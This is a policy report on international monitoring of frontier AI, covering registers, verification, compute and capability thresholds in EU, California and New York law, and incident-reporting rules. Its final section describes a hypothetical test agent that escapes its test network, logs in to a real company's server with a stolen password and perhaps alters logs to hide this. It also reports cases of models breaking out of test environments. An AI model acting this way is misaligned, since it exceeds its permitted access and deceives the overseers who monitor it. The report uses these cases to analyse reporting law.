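# International monitoring of advanced AI: institutional designs, shared definitions and pilots

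## What international monitoring of AI would involve

International monitoring of AI means regularly collecting and assessing information, across national borders, about advanced AI systems and the organisations that build them. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A small number of companies train these models in very large data centres, and people in nearly every country use them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a country that regulates its own developers well therefore remains exposed to accidents and misuse that begin under weaker rules elsewhere, and this argument still drives the debate. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect an AI developer. Governments have only voluntary company reports, joint tests, declarations and many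 proposals.

Pressure to go further grew in late 2026. On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The United States, by contrast, "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, Inquirer quoted a US representative as saying in a dispute over the choice of a UN scientific panel. But "oversight" covers several activities that require very different things of a state,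 and a government may accept one and refuse another.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a group of states agrees to require any developer that trains a model on more than 5,000 advanced chips to declare the training run to a shared register, giving the location, the dates and the number of chips. (Actual laws tend to set the threshold in arithmetic operations instead of chips.) A company declares a 30-day run on 10,000 chips at one data centre.

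Monitoring means that the register's staff file that declaration, compare it with the others and tell the member states how many large runs took place that year, where, and whether the number is rising. The staff do not verify what the company declares, but most member states previously had no way of getting this information.

Verification starts when the staff check the declaration against evidence independent of the company, which could include electricity use. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws about one kilowatt, the declared run should have used 10,000 kilowatts for 720 hours, or 7.2 million kilowatt-hours. If the grid operator's meter shows 15 million, the staff would ask the company to explain the difference. The difference would not prove a breach, because the company may have used the same building to serve its customers. Nor would a matching reading prove compliance,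 since the company could have carried out a second, undeclared run in another country.

Enforcement means imposing consequences once someone has established a breach. The company's home state might fine it, or the other states might close their markets to the model. The register's staff need not be involved.

Writers have not always distinguished between these activities. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in their literature review *International AI Institutions*, put monitoring and verification under "enforcement of standards or restrictions", along with bans, licences and export controls. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, sorted 17 existing and proposed mechanisms from AI and other fields. They separated "risk monitoring", where they put the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, from "accountability", where they put the International Atomic Energy Agency. They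 advised the UN to prioritise research, risk monitoring and coordination, arguing that the other functions need a consensus that states have not yet built.

A government that would never admit foreign inspectors might still join a register. But if nobody checks the declarations, a developer that leaves out an awkward fact does better than one that reports it, and the register may end up describing only the honest companies.

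Ho and colleagues ranked forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a more intrusive form, an international body reviews whether each country has adopted the right rules and sometimes whether it applies them, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering and the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, partly on the model of nuclear inspections. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive, and governments still have to choose how far to go.

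### What there is to monitor

Computing facilities are the hardest thing to hide because a large data centre needs land, a grid connection, cooling equipment and thousands of specialised chips, each of which leaves permits, invoices or delivery records. Ho and colleagues pointed out that the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain are concentrated in a small number of countries, so a few governments could gather much of the evidence. The researcher Balwit has proposed an international registry of advanced AI chips. All such evidence concerns computing capacity and reveals little about how the chips are used.

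Monitoring training runs would be more direct. A run leaves usage logs on the chips, a record of energy consumption and a series of saved copies of the unfinished model. The developer or its cloud provider holds nearly all of this, and much of it is commercially sensitive. Ho and colleagues hoped that automated monitoring could allow closer scrutiny of large runs without revealing secrets. They also cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four, so monitoring only the largest runs would miss it.

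Testers evaluate a finished model by giving it questions and tasks and recording what it does. This requires access to the model but no visit to the company. Results depend heavily on method, so two competent testers who make different choices can reach different verdicts on the same model. In July 2026 a network of national testing institutes completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the developer. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, the settings under which a model produces its answers, the scoring criteria, the logs to keep, and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company gives them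 access.

Most of the evidence of developers' safety practices is in documents. The practices Ho and colleagues had in mind were risk assessments before training and before release, measures against theft of the model, and a plan for spotting new dangers once people are using it. An outsider can read such documents quickly, but finding out whether staff follow them requires interviews and internal records, such as those of a release that managers delayed because a test went badly.

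Incidents are events in which an AI system causes grave harm, or other grave events listed in a reporting rule. Many parties besides the developer may have evidence of an incident, including victims, hospitals, police and journalists. But often only the developer knows about a near miss, which is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Guterres asked in Barbados for greater openness about both. In 2023, Mulgan and others had proposed a Global AI Observatory with a standardised incident database and a registry of the most important AI systems.

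These kinds of evidence arrive at different times. News of a large data centre may come a year or more before any model trained there reaches the public, but it does not show how dangerous those models will be. An incident report is evidence of actual harm, but it comes too late to protect the people affected. A mechanism that relies on only one kind of evidence will predictably miss what the others would show.

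### Institutions that could do it

Much of the vocabulary for possible institutions comes from two 2023 works, the paper by Ho and colleagues and the review by Maas and Villalobos. Both predate the UN's scientific panel on AI and the network of testing institutes. The paper makes early proposals and the review surveys such proposals, so neither is evidence that a given design works.

Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that somebody might need to perform internationally and grouped them into four imagined institutions:

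- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries to apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it.
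- An AI Safety Project would supply leading researchers with computing power and access to models for work on safety.

Only the Governance Organization would check compliance, and its proposers hedged even that idea because they saw several obstacles. International standard-setting is slow compared with AI development. States may stay out of a strict regime because they expect rivals to cheat in secret, or because they fear that inspectors will take state secrets. Someone also has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to fall under the regime. Several of the proposers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such an organisation would have to monitor, so they knew the subject but also had a stake in it.

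Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The models cover scientific assessment, standards, research, access to benefits, political agreement, enforcement and emergency response. Maas and Villalobos warned that states may be less willing to found such institutions than the number of proposals suggests, because they now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions.

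Both works sort institutions by what they would do. Separately, the proposals for who would own and run them take four forms.

The least disruptive option is to give an existing body a new mandate. Earlier writers suggested a coordinating committee for AI within the G20, and an AI ethics and safety unit within the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards. An existing body already has staff, members and a budget, but it also has old disputes and voting rules.

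A network of national bodies leaves legal power with each country. Each country's institute works under its own law and shares methods or results with the others. Such a network can start quickly because no country has to ratify a treaty, but it has only the information its members can obtain, and a country without an institute can contribute little.

Willing states can also form a club. Its members already agree on a good deal, so they can decide quickly, whereas very broad forums often adopt only what every member will accept. But Maas and Villalobos reported the view that a regime without China would be fractured and ineffective, and Ho and colleagues added that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Leaving countries out is a particular problem for monitoring, because the developers that a club most wants to know about may be outside it.

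Of the possible institutional forms, a new treaty organisation could most plausibly give international staff a legal right to enter facilities, because member states would bind themselves to admit them. It is also the slowest to set up and the most likely to fail in negotiations. Ho and colleagues noted that verification was contentious in the chemical weapons talks and that the Biological Weapons Convention never obtained a verification regime.

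### The forums now active

Five forums do most of the international work on the oversight of advanced AI.

| Forum | Members | Work on AI | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 states | Scientific panel; annual Global Dialogue | Can assess, discuss and recommend |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Ministers' and leaders' principles | Can agree on wording, which binds nobody |
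| G7 | Seven wealthy democracies, with the EU taking part | Hiroshima process for company reporting; talks on incident sharing | Can invite companies to report |
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | AI principles, policy data, publication of company reports | Can collect and publish what others volunteer |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Testing methods and joint tests | Can share methods; any legal powers belong to its members |

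None of the forums in the table can compel a developer to admit inspectors, hand over a model or answer questions. National governments and the EU can pass binding laws for their own territory, and some have, but none of the forums can pass laws that bind developers worldwide.

The UN has the broadest membership and a deliberately soft mandate. *A/RES/79/325* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that set the terms for the panel, requires the panel's yearly report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The testing network has far more technical skill but only ten members, and China is not one of them.

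The G20's direction on AI governance is in dispute. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) described an American campaign against new oversight bodies and noted that national regulators cite G20 language even though the G20 cannot compel anyone. In September, G20 ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" and to cooperate voluntarily. Leaders are due to consider the principles at their December summit in Florida. The principles ask governments to apply existing sector rules where appropriate and to confine new rules to real gaps. They do not call on governments to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) presented them that way. Supporters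 of international monitoring could work within the principles' wording, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham may soon try. He wants to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Why a pilot might come before a rule

A pilot is a limited trial of an oversight mechanism, designed to answer stated questions before governments decide whether to adopt the mechanism widely. For example, three states might try the register of training runs for a year at four data centres whose owners agree to take part. Before starting, they would write down their questions, such as how often the electricity check raises a false alarm, how many staff hours each declaration takes, and whether any confidential information leaks.

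Nobody can answer such questions yet, and a treaty that guesses at the answers is hard to amend. A trial also gives wary governments evidence rather than assurances. The Carolina Principles already ask governments to use evidence from real-world tests and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules, when they write or revise regulations. The ministers meant this mainly as a way to bring new products to market sooner, but the reasoning, which the United States has already endorsed, applies equally to oversight mechanisms.

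The main argument against waiting for a pilot is the time it would take. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a two-year trial could end with a well-tested method for a kind of model that no longer matters. A trial with volunteer companies can also establish that a check works on honest declarations, but it will reveal much less about whether the check catches a developer with something to hide, unless the organisers arrange for some participants to try to cheat. A government that dislikes a rule can also delay it by repeatedly asking for another trial. The one-year deadline Guterres proposed would leave time for a short pilot at most, or for a framework that starts with the parts already tried and adds others as results come in.

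## Deciding which models and developers are covered

The usefulness of a register of training runs depends on its rule for which runs to include. Suppose one member state counts all the computing that goes into a model and another counts only the main training run. The same model could then appear in the first state's return but not the second's, and anyone comparing the returns would mistake the different counting methods for a real difference between the countries. A vague rule also gives developers a lawful reason not to file.

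Inspectors depend on the definition even more than the register's clerks do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that inspectors must identify which models, data and code a developer used, and that this task is much the same whether a rule limits training operations or test scores. The paper treats the question of whether a technical limit serves its policy aim as separate and needing its own analysis.

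### The lines now in law

Legislators have mostly set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy".

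The EU uses two compute thresholds. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is excluded however much compute its training used. The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The model's provider must then test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

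A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this and keep meeting its duties in the meantime, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

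These duties have applied since August 2025. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI systems, but National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

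California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more computation than that. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. The revenue test exempts start-ups from these additional requirements, but it would also exempt a well-funded state laboratory that sells nothing, so it is a poor model for an international rule.

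New York's original test was 10^26 operations plus more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state then adopted California's definitions. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Its definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and nongovernmental groups, so the law seems not to cover government laboratories. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

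| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Additional test | Commission can designate models below the line | Revenue above $500 million brings more duties | Revenue above $500 million brings more duties |
| Who has the duties | Provider that places the model on the EU market | Developer that trains the model or starts to | Developer that trains the model or starts to, if nongovernmental |
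| Status, December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

All these thresholds become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, although it can change the figure without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions. It has to consider two criteria that an international register's definitions would also need to meet: whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

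### What the compute estimate leaves out

For a standard language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that it learns from. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to produce a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust it afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

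C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is at 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 36% of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties under California's SB 53.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, figures the Commission uses in an example, the earlier run of 10,000 chips for 30 days comes to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. At 35% utilisation it comes to 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, so a register that records only chips and dates would not show whether the run crossed it. The Commission also allows a 30% margin of error,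 so a model honestly declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

More seriously, 6ND describes a single pass of training on a fixed body of text, and developers now do much more than that.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from it takes about 6N. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model added 20 trillion tokens of these attempts, this would add 8 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would then be 10^26, equal to California's threshold, although the formula applied to the original text alone still gives 3.6 × 10^25. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes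 to a model's capabilities, but providers may leave out the compute used to train separate scoring models.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The formula includes the compute used to train on this data but not the compute used to generate it, which can be larger. If a developer generates ten samples for each one it keeps, using a model of the same size, generation takes 20N operations per token kept, compared with 6N for training. The Commission tells providers to count the compute for all ten samples unless the data is publicly accessible. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

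Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, creates a wider gap in coverage. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model trains on 5 trillion tokens generated by a 400-billion-parameter model. The training takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the developer adds the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate those tokens, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. The total is 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold, even though the small model may have gained much of the larger model's ability.

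When someone modifies a finished model, regulators also have to decide which developer to attribute the compute to. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for the example model is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these limits, and a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute.

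California counts the compute used for the original training and for later changes together. If a firm takes a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^25 to modify it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the result is a frontier model in California. The firm is not a provider in the EU, because it has used only 22% of the original compute. It is less clear whether California would treat the firm as a frontier developer, because the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold.

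None of these totals includes the computing used when people run a model. A 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, the answer takes about a hundred times as many operations and may be much better, with no change in training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found researchers divided over whether a threshold should count this computing. A developer would struggle to declare the amount in advance, since it depends on what users ask for and how much they will pay.

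### Lines based on capability

The alternative is a capability threshold, set by what a model can do in tests. The EU already has one in principle. Its law defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model can fall below it without becoming less dangerous. A fixed standard, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, would avoid that problem. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so two developers could truthfully report that their models are below the threshold while meaning quite different things.

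To share a capability threshold, states would need to use the same test, under the same conditions, with the same pass mark. Scholefield and colleagues reported that changing a prompt's wording can significantly alter a model's results, and that the UK's AISI did not think evaluations could certify a system as safe. They also described a disagreement about what a result means. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that a pass proves much less, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed a treaty on AI, would require developers to prove that their models are safe. Testers can narrow the technical differences, as their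 July 2026 guidance tries to do, but governments have to decide what must be proved and who must prove it.

Capability thresholds are also harder to apply early, because a developer can estimate compute before a training run but can't test a model until it exists. A company that wants to stay below a capability threshold also has little reason to elicit its model's best performance. The European Commission is supposed to specify the tools for judging high-impact capabilities, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that it had given the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority for the year. Its priorities included a review of the compute threshold.

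Compute thresholds and capability thresholds misclassify different models, so there is a good case for using both. Heim and Koessler describe compute as an "initial filter" that picks out a manageable number of models early, after which tests show which of them deserve close attention. EU law allows corrections in both directions. A provider can contest the classification of a large but weak model, and the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel (described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The distilled model at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP could be designated this way, but only if somebody noticed what it could do. A register that relied on designation would therefore need some money for testing models just below the threshold.

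### Legal terms that must match

Two governments can agree on a numerical threshold and still leave a model uncovered, because their laws place duties on different parties at different moments. California places them on the person who trained the model or initiated the training. The EU places them on the provider, the party that puts the model on the market under its own name, even if someone else trained it. If company A pays company B to train a model and then sells it, A is the provider in the EU, while in California the duty falls most clearly on B. For a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider.

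The EU and California also differ on when a model counts as released. In the EU, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, for example through a download, a chatbot or a programming interface. In California, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and the definition does not mention commerce. California excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can bring in outside testers without triggering the duties that come with release.

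The laws differ most on models used internally before release. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model used only to speed up a company's own research would probably not be covered. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York has a similar rule. This mismatch is a serious problem for a monitoring body because outsiders have the least evidence about models that only the developer can use.

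A developer that releases an open-weight model, publishing its parameters for anyone to download, cannot take back the copies. The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from its copyright rules, and the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. It also requires an open licence, which cannot ban commercial use or require firms with many users to obtain another licence. SB 53 has no comparable exemption in its definitions, and publishing a frontier model's weights fits its definition of deployment.

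The EU's rules apply to any model placed on its market, wherever the provider is based, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. If a company outside the EU builds someone else's model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer still counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer can therefore have to report on the same model to several governments, while one that trains and uses a model privately in a country without such a law may not have to report to any.

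### The least that states would have to agree

States could leave many of these differences alone. To run a shared register, I would not expect them to need one law, but they would need common answers on five points:

- Which models count: one compute line, with rules on what to include and a margin of error, and a way for any member to propose a capable model below it.
- Who reports: the organisation that decides on and controls the training run, including a government body, with a rule for when a later modifier takes over.
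- What triggers a report: the start of a run expected to cross the line, the first extensive internal use, and the first release, including publication of the weights.
- Which state receives it: perhaps the one where the developer has its headquarters, with the location of the data centre as a fallback.
- When members revise the line: at least once a year, given how quickly the existing numbers have aged.

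A common capability threshold could wait until testers and governments have settled on the tests.

The compute threshold would be contested. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, all at or below the EU's. In Europe, the concern is that 10^25 will soon cover tens of models. Heim and Koessler would allow revisions every couple of months, which would keep the threshold current but make it hard for a company to plan a long training run. Companies also say that the EU's existing distinctions on capability, modification and systemic risk are hard to interpret, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

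Some civil society groups object more to who applies the definitions than to the definitions themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding EU duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

The United States opposes all international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, as the EU's technology chief acknowledged in remarks reported by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. But a shared method of counting compute would not regulate anyone, and it could reach American developers through California law even without federal agreement, because the state must take the thresholds used in international standards into account when it reviews its definitions. Singer, Bateman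 and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to affect AI governance around the world. Congress could stop California from playing this role by passing a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

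## Sharing reports of serious AI incidents

Governments that cannot agree on which training runs to register might still agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents. They could do this without a treaty or foreign inspectors, and much of the groundwork exists. The OECD has published definitions and a common reporting form, and the EU and California already require some developers to report incidents. But governments do not appear to have a routine for passing reports about AI models to each other, and their rules differ on which events must be reported.

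### What counts as an incident

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases the OECD's definitions of AI incidents on the difference between actual and potential harm. Experts and government delegates took more than 18 months to agree on the definitions, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates legally protected rights. An incident is serious if it involves a death or a more severe form of one of these harms, such as a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD calls the event a disaster if it disrupts a whole community and may exceed the community's ability to cope.

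An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The category includes both near misses and risks that have not yet produced any event. An agent that broke into a hospital's network and left without touching anything would therefore be in the same category as a flaw in training data that has never affected anyone. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) instead defines near misses separately and limits them to serious incidents that were avoided.

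The OECD's category of incidents is broad enough to include copyright infringement during training and damage to a person's reputation. Perset and Aranda also leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious, which presumably made agreement easier. Two governments can therefore adopt the same definitions and still count different events as serious.

Counts of AI incidents already vary widely. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents in which the leading companies' products misbehaved. The figures could both be right if one is a count of whole episodes and the other a count of single actions, but a government that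 received only the totals could not tell whether this explained the difference.

### The OECD's common form

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out what an incident report should contain. They started with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the independent AI Incidents Database. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources, then added 19 to fill gaps. Officials from the European Commission and two US government bodies were among the co-chairs of the expert group that reviewed the drafts in 2024.

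Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the event
- how the AI system was related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are all optional. This suits a form that anyone can fill in, because a victim of fraud may not know which model the fraudster used. It would be a serious gap in reporting between governments, because two states that each received a report of the same break-in might be unable to tell that the reports matched. Perset and colleagues allow other bodies to make more of the criteria mandatory, and a version for use between states should require at least these four.

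The OECD published the form before it had been tested in practice. Perset and colleagues left testing to national authorities and to a planned feature that would let people submit incidents to the OECD's monitor. The entry *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* in the OECD's policy register lists the framework as active and non-binding. The EU and California each ask for different facts, and a description of what happened is about the only item that they and the OECD all require.

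The monitor gathers incidents from news reports, so it can pick up a deepfake scam that made headlines but will miss a failure that only a developer's engineers saw. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share may grow because more people are being harmed, or only because editors have become more interested.

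### Legal duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. Providers may follow the Code or show by other means that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In California, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets the reporting duties and uses the term "critical safety incident".

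| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control; some deception of the developer by its model |
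| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| First report | Within 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Follow-up | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amended report |
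| Near misses | Only as patterns connected to a serious incident | No general duty |
| Public information | No summary required | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough to start it. In the first report, the provider gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and its own response. It can submit a root cause analysis later.

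California asks for much less information: the date, a short plain statement, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Its reporting threshold is also much higher. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Three of the four categories of reportable incident apply only after harm has occurred. The 24-hour rule covers only events that fit one of these categories, so it will rarely produce a warning before the first injury.

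SB 53 contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights counts under the whistleblower protections even if it leads only to property damage, but the reporting requirement for companies covers such theft only if somebody dies or is injured.

### One event under three sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company tests whether an agent can find security flaws in a set of dummy computers. The agent runs on a frontier model that the company already sells in Europe. On Monday the agent finds a gap in the test network, uses a stolen password to log in to a real server at a small Dutch software firm, and copies a list of file names. Engineers notice on Wednesday and cut the connection. Nobody is harmed, the files contain no personal data, and the Dutch firm's service keeps running.

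Under the OECD's definitions, this is a hazard, and perhaps a serious one if the agent could plausibly have gone on to cause grave damage. But the definitions count financial harm to an organisation as harm to property, so the hazard arguably becomes an incident if the Dutch firm pays a consultant €20,000 to check its systems.

The EU's Code probably covers the event as a cybersecurity breach, in which case the company's first report is due by the following Monday. But the company's lawyers could argue that a harmless intrusion does not qualify. The Code's glossary does not define a "serious" breach, and the Act's definitions take precedence over it. The Act's definition of a serious incident, like the OECD's, depends on harm. The Act's exclusion for research models might also apply if the agent had run on a model the company had never released.

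In California, the company would probably not have to report the incident, because the agent did not touch the model's weights, injure anyone or cause a catastrophe. If the agent had also altered the test logs to hide the connection from the company's monitoring, the incident could fall under the category for deception, since the test was designed to elicit hacking and not deceit. Even then, the company would have to report it only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the company itself would be the first to judge.

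In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that EU law made the incident reportable but may not cover future ones. In California, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the state's reporting threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). California's law, which was written to give the state early evidence of danger, may therefore not have required a report of the OpenAI incident.

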